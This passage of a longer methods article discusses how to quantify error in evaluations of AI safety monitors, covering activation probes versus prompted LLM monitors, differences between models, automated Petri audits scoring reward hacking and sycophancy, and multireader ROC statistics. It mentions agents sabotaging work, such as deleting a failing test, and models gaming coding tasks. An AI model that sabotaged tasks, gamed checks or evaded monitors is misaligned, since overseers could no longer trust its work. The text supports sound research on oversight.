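- adversarial prompts in several languages (1,513)
- conversations involving software tools (734)
- medical transcriptions (604)
- texts about mental health (540)
- dialogues between doctors and patients (86)

Half of each dataset was high-stakes according to GPT-4o. The researchers had removed conversations that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, which tends to raise every monitor's AUC.

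The best probes had a mean AUC above 0.91 across the six datasets, comparable to language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The largest prompted models did better. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. The probes needed about a millionth of the computation because the monitored model produces the activations anyway. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using a probe as a first filter and sending uncertain cases to a language model. This combination counts as a single reader with its own AUC. It often did better than either part alone but did not beat the strongest prompted model.

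McKenzie and colleagues trained each probe and each fine-tuned model three times with different seeds, and their error bars show 95% confidence over the three runs. They gave the prompted monitors no error bars, reasoning that a deterministic method has none. But a prompted monitor's AUC is still an estimate from a sample of conversations, and a different sample would have given a different value, even though rerunning the monitor on the same conversations would change nothing.

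Hanley and McNeil's formula can be used to estimate this missing error. For a monitor with an AUC of 0.91, it gives a standard error of about 0.033 on the 86 doctor-patient dialogues and 0.006 on the 2,984 chatbot conversations. For the mean over the six datasets, the standard error is about 0.007, or a margin of roughly 0.013 either way at 95% confidence. Every monitor in the comparison has this error, whether trained or prompted, but some of it would cancel in a comparison between two monitors because they scored the same conversations. Maloof (2002), in *On machine learning, ROC analysis, and statistical tests of significance*, had already warned machine-learning researchers against ignoring this source of error.

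The error bars on the trained monitors also omit that variance. They exclude variation in the training data as well, because all three runs used the same texts. Three runs are also very few for estimating variation between seeds. If differences between runs follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the one calculated from three runs. For the probes, resampling the training texts would be a practical way to include variation in the training data, since each probe took at most two hours to train on one graphics processor once the activations were available.

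The results for the prompted monitors don't account for the choice of prompt. McKenzie and colleagues wrote four templates, compared them on separate development data, and kept one for each model. They report that the template could matter a great deal, especially for smaller models. Because they chose it on separate data, each prompted monitor can legitimately be treated as a fixed reader. But a claim that probes match "prompted 8-billion-parameter models" treats prompts as random, so its error bar would have to include the variation across templates.

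Ordinary training settings can affect a fine-tuned monitor's score as much as any source of variation the error bars cover. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B and found that changing the number of small batches combined before each update moved its AUC on one development dataset from about 0.9 to below 0.7. A fine-tuned monitor may therefore score poorly because of its training settings, and running more seeds with the same settings would only confirm the poor result.

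### Are language models a sample from a population?

A claim about "LLM monitors" in general treats models as a random factor. This adds more uncertainty when models differ more in how they judge the same material. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) measured these differences for financial texts in *Same Text, Different Numbers*. They gave seven models, each from a different company, the parts of 1,946 earnings calls in which executives of large US firms answer analysts' questions. Every model scored every call on 13 measures, using identical prompts and a temperature of 0.

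Boustanifar and Mansouri divided the variance of the scores into three parts: differences between calls that the models agree on, differences in the models' average scores, and a remainder that comes from models scoring particular calls higher or lower than expected from the first two.

| Measure | Differences between calls | Models' average levels | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 74% | 10% | 16% |
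| Uncertainty | 21% | 62% | 17% |
| Integrity | 13% | 59% | 28% |
| Specificity ratio | 4% | 68% | 28% |
| Average of all 13 | 34.4% | 33.4% | 32.2% |

The last two columns add up to the model-related share, which averages 65.6% over the 13 measures and ranges from 26% for sentiment to 96% for the specificity ratio. The 96% is surprising because the prompt gave an explicit rule, which was to count the names, dates, amounts and similar details, then divide by the number of words. But the models' word counts ranged from about a tenth of the true number to more than double. Substituting the true word counts would have raised the average rank correlation between models from 0.23 to 0.47. Even with a precise definition, models evidently aren't interchangeable if they can't apply it accurately.

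In other cases the models cited the same evidence but scored it differently. OpenAI's model and Alibaba's Qwen both cited a discussion of tariffs by one retailer's executives, but OpenAI's model scored the call's political risk at 0.75 and Qwen scored it at 0. Two monitors could disagree in this way over whether an agent that deletes a failing test is committing sabotage or tidying up.

These percentages would not carry over directly to oversight. The share due to cases depends on how much the cases differ, and a set of transcripts in which half contain sabotage probably varies more than a set of earnings calls. How much the middle column matters also depends on the measure of performance, since a uniform shift in a model's scores affects its flags but not its AUC. Averaging the seven models' scores for uncertainty gave a reliability of 0.90 for ranking the calls but only 0.65 for the scores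 themselves, where 1 is perfect. The 0.65 figure treats the companies as a sample from a larger population. The remainder includes any run-to-run noise, because each model scored each call only once.

The best argument for treating models as a sample is that people will generalize from them anyway. If a paper tests seven models and concludes that LLM monitors catch more sabotage than people do, its audience will apply that conclusion to an eighth model, so the error bar should allow for differences between models. A developer who replaces the monitor every few months also needs to know how well the next one is likely to do. Nobody drew the seven models at random, but radiologists in reader studies are seldom a random sample either. In both cases the analyst has to argue that the readers tested resemble those the conclusion is about.

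One objection to averaging over models is that a developer can test all the available models and use the best one for everything, whereas a hospital needs many radiologists and cannot send every image to the best one. For the developer's decision, the models are fixed and their average performance is irrelevant.

Models from the same family can also share mistakes, as the Claude monitors in Apollo Research's study did. Ten models from three companies count as ten readers only if models from the same company are no more alike than models from different companies. If models from the same company were identical, the ten would count as three readers. With a correlation of 0.5 between the AUCs of models from the same company, the design effect is about 2.2, so the ten models carry as much information as four or five independent ones.

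The population of models also changes quickly. Boustanifar and Mansouri rescored 250 of the calls with newer models from OpenAI and Google, released by September 2026. The correlation between the two companies' models rose from 0.37 to 0.61 for the specificity ratio and from 0.68 to 0.73 for the clarity of management's answers, and stayed near 0.9 for sentiment. At least for the specificity ratio, an estimate of between-model variance from the older pair would have been too high for the newer pair, and the next generation could just as well diverge.

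Despite these objections, a general claim about language models should still account for variation between models, because leaving it out amounts to assuming it is zero. But a confidence interval for "language models" based on a handful of them is a rough guide at best. Researchers should also report each model's result separately, so that someone choosing a monitor can use those results instead of the average. If the models come from fewer than four companies, it is safer to treat the models as fixed and name them in the conclusion.

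### The context an auditor receives

If a model receives other material besides its prompt, its name and prompt do not fully specify the reader. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (*Audit tools of the trade*, 2026) tested how such material affects automated audits with Petri, an open-source tool. In Petri, an auditor model invents a scenario and simulates the user and the computer environment, a target model acts in that scenario, and judge models score the target's behaviour from 1 to 10. If the case is the target model, the reader is the auditor, the context and the judges together.

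Slater and colleagues gave some auditors a real codebase for inspiration, and others transcripts of the target's behavior on a related benchmark. The scores for reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks, changed greatly. Each figure in the table is an average over about 20 audits.

| Auditor and target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
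|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |

With no extra material, Grok 4.5 scored 4.8 when it audited itself and 1.7 under the other auditor. With Grok as the auditor, the same target's score ranged from 1.3 to 9.1 depending on the material. The 20 audits behind each score are repeated readings of one case by one reader. For Grok auditing itself without extra material, the 95% confidence interval of 3.65 to 5.90 implies that single audits had a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. More audits of that case would estimate the 4.8 more precisely, but would not show that adding a codebase lowers the score to 1.3.

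Some of these changes may be real differences in the target's behaviour, because an auditor that receives different material builds different test scenarios. A monitor that scores finished transcripts does not have this problem, and these results don't show how sensitive such monitors are to context. The three judges did score finished transcripts, and their agreement was moderate, between 0.63 and 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Slater and colleagues averaged the judges' scores, which made the panel a single component of the reader.

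The effects were also hard to predict. The abstract of the paper describing the benchmark, given to the auditor without any transcripts, produced most of the increase seen with the transcripts. When Slater and colleagues used another team's instructions for eliciting reward hacking, the transcripts made no difference, but a library of codebases still lowered the scores in three of the four pairings. For sycophancy, which here meant supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user, giving GPT-5.6 Sol the codebase lowered DeepSeek's score from 5.7 to 4.1 and raised Grok's from 3.4 to 5.0. Subtracting a fixed leniency for each auditor, as *GIM* does for its judges, could not correct both shifts.

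## How the error in an average AUC divides between readers and cases

Suppose four reviewers, working unaided, score 40 agent transcripts, 20 harmful and 20 benign. Some months later, when they have forgotten the transcripts, they score them again with an LLM monitor's verdict beside each one. Their AUCs, all invented, are as follows.

| Reviewer | Unaided | With the monitor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
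| 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

All four readers improve, and a paired t test on their gains gives a p-value of 0.02. But the test doesn't account for the choice of transcripts. If the monitor happens to be unusually good on these 40, all four gains are too large.

The mixed models that Judd and colleagues recommended to psychologists can't be applied directly to AUCs, because they require an outcome for each pairing of a person and an item. A single transcript has no AUC, since an AUC is calculated by comparing harmful transcripts with benign ones. In 1995, Obuchowski and Rockette avoided this problem by using each reader's AUC as the outcome and allowing the errors in different AUCs to be correlated.

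### The Obuchowski–Rockette model

The model describes the AUC of reader j under condition i as a sum of five terms:

AUCᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

- μ is the overall average.
- τᵢ is the effect of the condition, which is fixed. Here the two conditions are reading unaided and reading with the monitor.
- Rⱼ is the reader's general skill, which varies among readers with variance Var(R).
- (τR)ᵢⱼ is the condition-by-reader interaction, with variance Var(T\*R). It allows some reviewers to benefit more from the monitor than others do.
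- εᵢⱼ is the error, with variance Var(error). It is the gap between the AUC that the reader got on these transcripts and the reader's true AUC, meaning the average over many sets of transcripts.

Hillis and Schartz show that the interaction variance, Var(T\*R), is half the variance of the readers' true gains, which is easier to picture. In the study of aortic tears described in the first section, which compared two kinds of image, the estimate of Var(T\*R) was 0.0002, so the true gains had a standard deviation of about 0.02. Since the average gain was 0.044, about 95% of similar radiologists would have true gains between 0.005 and 0.083.

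The error term combines chance variation in which cases were chosen with within-reader variance. Researchers can separate the two only if readers judge the same cases twice, but a single reading sets an upper limit on within-reader variance, equal to Var(error) − Cov1 − (Cov2 − Cov3). The next paragraphs explain the three covariances. In the aorta study, this limit was 0.00035, or 44% of the error variance. For a deterministic monitor such as a probe, all of the error comes from the choice of cases.

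### What the three covariances mean

Two AUCs from the same transcripts tend to be too high or too low together. The model distinguishes three kinds of pair.

Cov1 is the covariance between the errors in one reader's AUCs under two conditions. If the 40 transcripts include several that reviewer 3 finds unusually hard, with or without the monitor, both of that reviewer's AUCs will be too low.

Cov2 is the covariance between the errors of two readers under the same condition. For example, reviewers 1 and 2, both unaided, may miss the same piece of subtle sabotage.

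Cov3 is the covariance between the errors of two readers under different conditions, such as reviewer 1 unaided and reviewer 2 with the monitor. It reflects transcripts that are hard for nearly everyone, with or without the monitor.

The model assumes that Cov3 is at least zero and that Cov1 and Cov2 are each at least as large as Cov3. In the aorta study, dividing each covariance by the error variance gave correlations of 0.43 for both Cov1 and Cov2, and 0.30 for Cov3.

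The difference Cov2 − Cov3 matters most for comparing conditions. If the transcripts that are hard to judge unaided are just as hard with the monitor, an unusually hard set of transcripts lowers both averages equally, and the error cancels out of the gain. Cov2 and Cov3 are then about equal. But a monitor may help reviewers on some transcripts and mislead them on others. The average gain then depends on how many transcripts of each kind the study happened to include, and Cov2 exceeds Cov3.

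### Estimating covariances from one set of transcripts

The experimenters have only one set of 40 transcripts, so they have to infer how the AUCs would have varied with other sets. There are three common methods.

The *jackknife* recomputes all eight AUCs (four reviewers under two conditions) 40 times, leaving out a different transcript each time. To estimate the covariance between two AUCs, the analyst subtracts each AUC's mean from its 40 values, multiplies the two deviations for each left-out transcript, adds up the 40 products and multiplies the total by 39/40.

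In the *bootstrap*, the analyst builds new sets of transcripts by drawing 20 harmful and 20 benign ones from the originals with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst recomputes the eight AUCs for each of perhaps a thousand such sets, then calculates their covariances directly across the sets.

DeLong and colleagues' 1988 method needs no resampling, but it works only for the empirical AUC, which is computed by comparing pairs of harmful and benign transcripts. For each reviewer, every harmful transcript gets a value, the share of benign transcripts it outscores, and every benign transcript gets the share of harmful ones that outscore it. Ties count half. The covariance between two reviewers' AUCs is the sample covariance of their values on the harmful transcripts, divided by the number of harmful transcripts, plus the same quantity for the benign ones.

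We can try this on reviewers A and B from the small grid in the first section, who scored three harmful and three benign transcripts.

| Transcript | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harmful 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Harmful 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Benign 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Benign 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Benign 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The covariance is 0.056 over the harmful transcripts and 0.028 over the benign ones. Dividing each by three and adding the results gives a covariance of 0.028 between the two reviewers' AUCs. The same formula gives variances of 0.037 for A's AUC and 0.062 for B's, so the correlation is 0.58. Two thirds of the covariance comes from the harmful transcripts, mainly because both reviewers did worst on the third harmful transcript. Six transcripts are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the same calculation applies to larger samples.

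Eight AUCs form 28 pairs. Four pairs come from the same reviewer under both conditions, 12 from two reviewers under one condition, and 12 from two reviewers under different conditions. Analysts average the covariance estimates within each group to get Cov1, Cov2 and Cov3, and average the eight variances to get Var(error). According to *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, this averaging is the usual practice with all three methods.

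Suppose the example has Var(error) = 0.0060, Cov1 = 0.0044, Cov2 = 0.0035 and Cov3 = 0.0025. The variance is realistic, since Hanley and McNeil's formula gives almost the same value for an AUC of 0.76 on 20 harmful and 20 benign transcripts. The correlations are higher than in the aorta study.

### From the covariances to the F test

Start with the average AUC under one condition. If the panel has r readers, its variance is

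[Var(R) + Var(T\*R) + Var(error) + (r − 1)Cov2] / r

As r grows, this variance approaches Cov2. With a Cov2 of 0.0035, the standard error can't fall below 0.059, however many reviewers score these 40 transcripts.

To estimate this variance, the analyst divides the variance of the reviewers' AUCs by r, as in an ordinary analysis of the reviewers, and then adds Cov2. The four unaided AUCs have a variance of 0.0027, and a quarter of that is 0.0007. Adding Cov2 brings the total to 0.0042, so the standard error is 0.065, compared with 0.026 from the spread among reviewers alone. The 95% confidence interval for the unaided average of 0.72 widens from 0.64–0.80 to 0.59–0.85.

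In a comparison, each reader's general skill cancels out, because it affects both of that reader's AUCs. The variance of one reader's observed gain is 2[Var(T\*R) + Var(error) − Cov1], and the covariance between two readers' gains is 2(Cov2 − Cov3). The variance of the average gain is therefore

(2/r) × [Var(T\*R) + Var(error) − Cov1 + (r − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]

Rearranging this formula divides the error into three parts. The table gives each part's share of the variance of the average gain.

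| Part | Formula | How to reduce it | Invented example | Aorta study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True differences in gain among readers | 2Var(T\*R)/r | More readers | 1% | 19% |
| Errors peculiar to one reader | 2[Var(error) − Cov1 − (Cov2 − Cov3)]/r | More readers or more cases | 13% | 33% |
| Errors common to the whole panel | 2(Cov2 − Cov3) | More cases | 86% | 49% |

In the invented example, an unlimited number of reviewers would reduce the standard error of the average gain only from 0.048 to 0.045. In the aorta study, an unlimited number of readers would have left about half of the variance.

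The test compares the observed gain with this error, using two *mean squares*. With two conditions, MS(T) is r/2 times the square of the average gain, and MS(T\*R) is half the sample variance of the readers' gains. The four reviewers' gains of 0.10, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.04 average 0.08, so MS(T) is 2 × 0.08² = 0.0128. The variance of these gains is 0.00133, so MS(T\*R) is 0.00067.

If the monitor made no difference on average, MS(T) would on average equal the expression in square brackets in the formula for the average gain. MS(T\*R) is too small to be a fair comparison, because an error common to all the gains doesn't affect the spread among them. Its expected value is Var(T\*R) + Var(error) − Cov1 − (Cov2 − Cov3), which is too low by exactly r(Cov2 − Cov3). The test adds the missing amount:

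F = MS(T) / [MS(T\*R) + r max(Cov2 − Cov3, 0)]

The maximum is needed because noise sometimes makes the estimate of Cov2 smaller than the estimate of Cov3, which could otherwise make the denominator too small or even negative. In the example, the denominator is 0.00067 + 4 × 0.001 = 0.00467, so F is 2.74.

### Degrees of freedom

To turn F into a p-value, the analyst needs the denominator's *degrees of freedom*, a measure of how precisely the data determine the denominator. Obuchowski and Rockette used (t − 1)(r − 1), where t is the number of conditions. In the example, this gives 3 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.20. Their formula made the test far too cautious. The textbook chapter *Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis* describes a simulation of 2,000 studies in which the two conditions were equally good. A test at the 5% level should have found a false difference in about 100 of them,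 but the original method found none. The chapter also reports that Robert Wagner, a specialist in these methods, saw the sample-size tables based on the original degrees of freedom and doubted that anyone could run a study as large as they required.

Hillis (2007), in *A comparison of denominator degrees of freedom methods*, proposed the formula that analysts now use:

df = (t − 1)(r − 1) × {[MS(T\*R) + r max(Cov2 − Cov3, 0)] / MS(T\*R)}²

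The reason is that MS(T\*R) is estimated from only a few readers and is very uncertain, while the covariances are estimated more precisely because they use all the cases. Adding them to MS(T\*R) therefore gives a total with less relative uncertainty. In the example, the denominator is seven times MS(T\*R), so the degrees of freedom are 3 × 7² = 147 and the p-value is 0.10. When Cov2 − Cov3 is zero or negative, the formula gives the original degrees of freedom.

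The formula treats the covariances as known exactly. This is reasonable with several hundred transcripts but optimistic with 40, so the figure of 147 overstates how much we can learn about the error from the data.

The result also depends heavily on Cov2 − Cov3. Hillis and Schartz cite 20 radiology comparisons, all from two original studies, in which Cov2 − Cov3 was at most 1.4% of the error variance. In the invented example it is 17%, and in the aorta study it was 13%. If it were 1.4% in the example, F would be 12.8 on about 7 degrees of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.01. That is lower than the 0.02 from the t test that ignored the transcripts, even though the denominator increases by half. The p-value falls because the degrees of freedom more than double, which has a larger effect when there are so few reviewers.

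Estimating Cov2 − Cov3 requires the scores for individual transcripts, not just the reviewers' AUCs. If a paper publishes only one AUC per reviewer and condition, outsiders can't check whether its result holds for new transcripts. Publishing either the scores or the variance and covariance estimates would solve this, though Hillis and Schartz say radiologists rarely publish the estimates.

### Three analyses and the claims they support

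The same mean squares and covariances also give tests that treat only the readers or only the cases as a sample.

If the cases are fixed, the test needs no extra term for the choice of transcripts. It is F = MS(T)/MS(T\*R), with t − 1 and (t − 1)(r − 1) degrees of freedom. With two conditions, this is the paired t test from the start of the section, and the F of 19.2 is the square of its t statistic.

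If the readers are fixed, their true differences in gain no longer add error, and the denominator becomes Var(error) − Cov1 + (r − 1)max(Cov2 − Cov3, 0). Because this denominator comes entirely from the covariance estimates, the analyst multiplies the ratio by t − 1 and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with t − 1 degrees of freedom.

For each analysis, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is the average gain plus or minus a multiple of √(2 × denominator / r). The multiple is 1.96 for fixed readers and otherwise comes from the t distribution with the test's degrees of freedom.

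| What the analysis treats as a sample | Denominator | F or chi-squared | p | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers only | 0.00067 | 19.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.14 |
| Transcripts only | 0.00460 | 2.8 | 0.10 | −0.01 to 0.17 |
| Both | 0.00467 | 2.7 | 0.10 | −0.02 to 0.18 |

The analysis that accounts only for variation among reviewers supports the claim that similar reviewers would, on average, do better with the monitor on these 40 transcripts. That could be useful if the transcripts were a fixed certification test, but a developer who wants to deploy the monitor needs to know about new transcripts. The analysis that accounts only for variation among transcripts applies to these four reviewers reading new transcripts, which is what matters if they are the company's whole review team. The analysis that accounts for both applies to similar reviewers reading similar transcripts,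 and it is inconclusive because the data are compatible with both a large benefit and a small loss.

In this example it hardly matters whether the reviewers are fixed or random, because the choice of transcripts accounts for most of the error. In the aorta study the error was split more evenly between radiologists and patients, and the published estimates show how the result depends on which of them are treated as a sample. With only the radiologists treated as a sample, the difference of 0.044 has a p-value of 0.04 and an interval from 0.003 to 0.085. With only the patients treated as a sample, the p-value is 0.02 and the interval runs from 0.007 to 0.081. Both results are significant at the conventional 5% level, but when both radiologists and patients are treated as samples, the p-value rises to 0.052 and the difference is no longer significant. An investigator who chose the analysis after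 seeing the results could therefore have reported a significant difference from the same data.

When the estimate of Cov2 is no larger than that of Cov3, the analysis that accounts for variation in both reviewers and cases gives the same F and p-value as the analysis that accounts for reviewers only. This happened in a real comparison of chest X-rays on film and on screen, in which four radiologists read 95 images. The first analysis still allows for variation in cases, but it estimates their contribution as zero. With so few images, that estimate could easily be too low.

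### Pseudovalues: the Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz method

Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz had approached the problem differently in 1992. They used the jackknife to invent an outcome for each case, so that they could then apply an ordinary mixed model. For a reader with a given AUC on c cases, the *pseudovalue* of case k is

c × (AUC on all the cases) − (c − 1) × (AUC without case k)

Suppose reviewer 1 has an AUC of 0.70 on the 40 transcripts. If leaving out one transcript raises the AUC to 0.71, that transcript's pseudovalue is 40 × 0.70 − 39 × 0.71 = 0.31. If leaving out another lowers the AUC to 0.69, its pseudovalue is 1.09. A low pseudovalue means that the transcript lowered the reviewer's AUC. An AUC can't exceed 1, but a pseudovalue above 1 isn't a problem here.

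The example has 320 pseudovalues, one for each combination of four reviewers, two conditions and 40 transcripts. The analyst fits a model with condition as a fixed effect, reader and case as random effects, and all interactions among the three. *Effect of Image Enhancement Filters on the Detection of Periapical Radiolucent Lesions*, a dental study, used such pseudovalues, leaving out each of 56 cases in turn.

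This can give results identical to those from modelling the AUCs directly. *A comparison of the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz and Obuchowski-Rockette methods* shows that the two methods agree when they use the same accuracy measure, covariance estimation method and degrees of freedom. For a fully crossed study, this means using jackknife covariances in the Obuchowski–Rockette method and the newer degrees of freedom in both. The original Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz degrees of freedom could be close to zero, which made some confidence intervals extremely wide. *Recent Developments in the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz Procedure for Multireader ROC Study Analysis* reports that later corrections improved the method in simulations and gave more significant results on two real datasets.

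Most new work builds on the Obuchowski–Rockette version. The original method worked but had little theoretical justification, because its mixed model assumes that the pseudovalues of different cases are independent, even though they all come from the same few AUCs. According to the textbook chapter on the Obuchowski–Rockette method, the original method can be relied on only for the empirical AUC.

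Pseudovalues are also harder to interpret. A paper by Rockette and colleagues reported 20 estimates of Var(T\*R), 14 of them above 0.125. Such values are impossible if true AUCs lie between 0.5 and 1, because gains would then lie between −0.5 and 0.5, their variance could not exceed 0.25, and Var(T\*R) is half of that variance. Hillis and Schartz suspect that Rockette and colleagues forgot to divide by the number of cases, 529, as the pseudovalue version requires. Dividing brings the estimates down to between 0.00013 and 0.00087, which is a normal range.

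### Counting pairs: the U-statistic method

In 2006 Gallas published a method that needs no model of the readers. It relies on the empirical AUC being an average of simple comparisons. As *Variance of the area under the nonparametric ROC curve* explains, Bamber showed in 1975 that this AUC is the same as the Mann–Whitney statistic, which belongs to a class of averages called *U-statistics*. The variance of a U-statistic has an exact formula.

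Each comparison involves one reader, one harmful case and one benign case. The panel's average AUC is the mean score (1, ½ or 0) over all comparisons, so its square is the mean of all products of two scores. The two comparisons in a product may or may not share a reader, a harmful case or a benign case, which makes eight types of product. Gallas's method estimates the average product of each type, called a *moment*, and combines the eight moments into a variance, using weights that depend only on the study's design.

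For a single condition, an unbiased estimate of the variance of the average AUC is the square of the observed average AUC minus the average product of pairs of comparisons that share no reader or case. The two comparisons in such a pair are independent, so their average product estimates the square of the true AUC. The square of the observed average AUC exceeds the square of the true AUC, on average, by the variance.

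The grid in the first section, with four reviewers and six transcripts, has 36 comparisons. Multiplying each comparison by every comparison, including itself, gives 1,296 products, of which 432 involve two comparisons that share no reviewer or transcript. Those 432 products average 0.602, while the square of the panel's average AUC of 0.792 is 0.627. The difference of 0.025 is the estimated variance of the average AUC, and its square root gives a standard error of 0.16. The spread among the four reviewers alone gave 0.09, so including the choice of transcripts increases the standard error by about 70%.

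To compare two conditions, the analyst estimates the variance for each in the same way, adds the two variances, and subtracts twice the covariance between the conditions. The covariance comes from products of one score from each condition. The method does not assume that reader effects are normally distributed or that all pairs of readers have the same covariance. Missing readings cause little trouble, because the analyst averages the available products and adjusts the weights.

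Wen and Gallas (2023), in *Expanding to Arbitrary Study Designs*, extended methods based on analysis of variance to studies of how closely readers' measurements agree. These methods need more care when some readings are missing, because the sums of squares used to estimate variance can then depend on the order in which the analyst enters readers and cases into the model. One common way of avoiding this dependence gave unreliable results.

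The U-statistic method works only for measures with an unbiased variance estimate, such as the empirical AUC, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. This excludes the area under a smooth curve fitted to the scores. The method can also produce a negative variance estimate, because it subtracts one noisy estimate from another.

Hillis (2023), in *Relationship between Obuchowski-Rockette-Hillis and Gallas methods*, proved that the Gallas and Obuchowski–Rockette methods give the same variance if the latter uses unbiased covariance estimates and lets Cov2 − Cov3 be negative. The methods still differ in how they prevent negative variances and in their degrees of freedom, but the choice between them rarely matters much for a fully crossed comparison of empirical AUCs.

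### Resampling readers and cases

The bootstrap can also replace the whole analysis. The analyst draws four reviewers, 20 harmful transcripts and 20 benign ones, each with replacement from the original set of that size, then recomputes the average gain for that sample. After several thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the gains is a rough confidence interval. The method works for any measure, including ones with no variance formula, and takes a few lines of code.

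Resampling with replacement is biased in two ways with small panels. When four reviewers are drawn this way from a panel of four, the sample includes fewer than three different people on average, and such samples understate the variation among reviewers by a quarter. The method also overstates the effect of errors specific to one reviewer on one transcript, because those errors vary both when the reviewers change and when the transcripts change.

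On the small grid, averaging over every possible resample gives a variance of 0.030 for the panel's average AUC, compared with the unbiased estimate of 0.025. This makes the bootstrap's standard error 0.17 instead of 0.16. The error is tolerable here, but with different data it could be larger or in the other direction. *Multireader, Multicase Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* found a similar pattern in three published datasets. With readers treated as random, the Beiden–Wagner–Campbell method, which relies on bootstrapping, tended to give wider intervals than the Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz and Obuchowski–Rockette methods. With readers fixed, the three methods gave almost identical results.

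Resampling only the transcripts is a different analysis because it treats the reviewers as fixed. If a paper reports "bootstrap confidence intervals" but not what was resampled, the scope of its conclusion is unclear.

### When the assumptions fail

The Obuchowski–Rockette model assumes that reader effects and interactions are normally distributed and independent, that Var(error) is the same for every AUC, and that each type of covariance is the same for every pair of AUCs it applies to. None of these assumptions is exactly true. AUCs can't exceed 1, so the distribution of skill among very good monitors must be lopsided. In the invented example, the reviewers' AUCs also span 0.12 without the monitor but only 0.04 with it, because the weakest reviewers gained the most.

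If some pairs of readers have much more in common than others, the covariances are unequal. The denominator of F is still about right, because the variance of the average gain depends only on the average covariances, but the p-value is less accurate. A difference in spread between the conditions matters little for the comparison, which uses only the gains, and the analyst can compute the interval for each condition from that condition's data alone.

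Dependence among the readers is a greater problem. Cov2 accounts for errors that readers share because they read the same cases, but not for similarity in the readers' skill. The error bar is therefore too narrow if several of the monitors in a study come from one company and are good or bad together.

Most evidence on how well the tests work comes from simulations with normally distributed ratings. In *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, Hillis simulated studies with 3, 5 or 10 readers and either 25 or 50 cases of each kind, in which the two conditions were equally good. The Obuchowski–Rockette test at the 5% level found a false difference in 5.0% of the studies on average, and in 4.1% to 6.4% depending on the setting. The highest rates came from studies with three readers. Using DeLong's covariances instead of unbiased ones made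 almost no difference. In a separate set of simulations with five readers, making the ratings of diseased cases more variable than those of healthy ones, as they often are in practice, had little effect.

In some simulations, the two conditions being compared were identical, so Cov2 equalled Cov3 and no reader truly did better under either. A developer faces a similar situation when comparing two versions of a monitor whose prompts differ by one sentence. The test remained valid, though slightly conservative in most settings. But without the rule that replaces a negative Cov2 − Cov3 with zero, the variance estimate was negative in 10% of studies with three readers and 25 cases of each kind, and those studies had no valid test. With ten readers and 50 cases of each kind, the estimate was negative in only 0.3% of studies. The unconstrained U-statistic estimate is negative at the same rates.

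These simulations support using the test with five or more readers who resemble a random sample. They don't cover panels where one reader performs very badly, or monitors with AUCs so close to 1 that a few transcripts determine the difference between them. For such data, it makes sense to run the U-statistic method as well, and to repeat the analysis leaving out one reader at a time, because a conclusion that depends on one reader is unreliable whichever formula is used.

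Free software covers all these methods. The University of Iowa distributes a program for the Obuchowski–Rockette and Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz analyses, in standalone and SAS versions. The R package *MRMCaov* performs the Obuchowski–Rockette analysis for AUCs, catch rates, false-alarm rates and user-defined measures. Gallas's R package, which handles AUCs and measures of agreement, is on the page *@brandon-gallas at GitHub*. The University of Arizona's *OneShot MRMC* is a fast implementation of Gallas's 2006 method for large datasets. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* is a close model for a study of reviewers with and without a monitor. It used R to compare readers' AUCs with and without an AI aid, and treated both readers and cases as random.

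## Comparing one automated monitor with a panel of people

A company that wants to know whether an LLM monitor could replace its reviewers has to compare the monitor working alone with the reviewers working unaided on the same transcripts. Comparing reviewers with and without the monitor's help can't answer that question. The comparison it needs is between a sample of people and a single monitor.

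A monitor that the company will deploy exactly as tested is a fixed reader, but its AUC still depends on which transcripts it is tested on. Suppose it has an AUC of 0.80 on the 40 transcripts from the previous section, where the four invented reviewers averaged 0.72 unaided. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, this AUC has a standard error of 0.07, almost as large as the 0.08 gap between the monitor and the panel.

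### The monitor's AUC is not a known constant

Mammography researchers faced this problem when they compared radiologists with computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks and scores suspicious regions of an image. In a 2013 study by Hupse and colleagues, which Dev Chakraborty describes in *Standalone CAD*, nine radiologists and a CAD program read 200 mammograms, 80 with a cancerous mass and 120 with no disease. Hupse and colleagues used a t test to compare the radiologists' results with the program's single result. The test doesn't account for how the choice of mammograms affected both the radiologists' results and the program's.

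An analyst could add Cov2, the covariance between the errors of two readers, to the panel's error bar and then check whether the monitor's AUC falls inside it. This corrects only half of the mistake, because it still treats the monitor's AUC as exact. The variance of the difference has three terms:

Var(panel's average) + Var(monitor's AUC) − 2 × Cov(panel's average, monitor's AUC)

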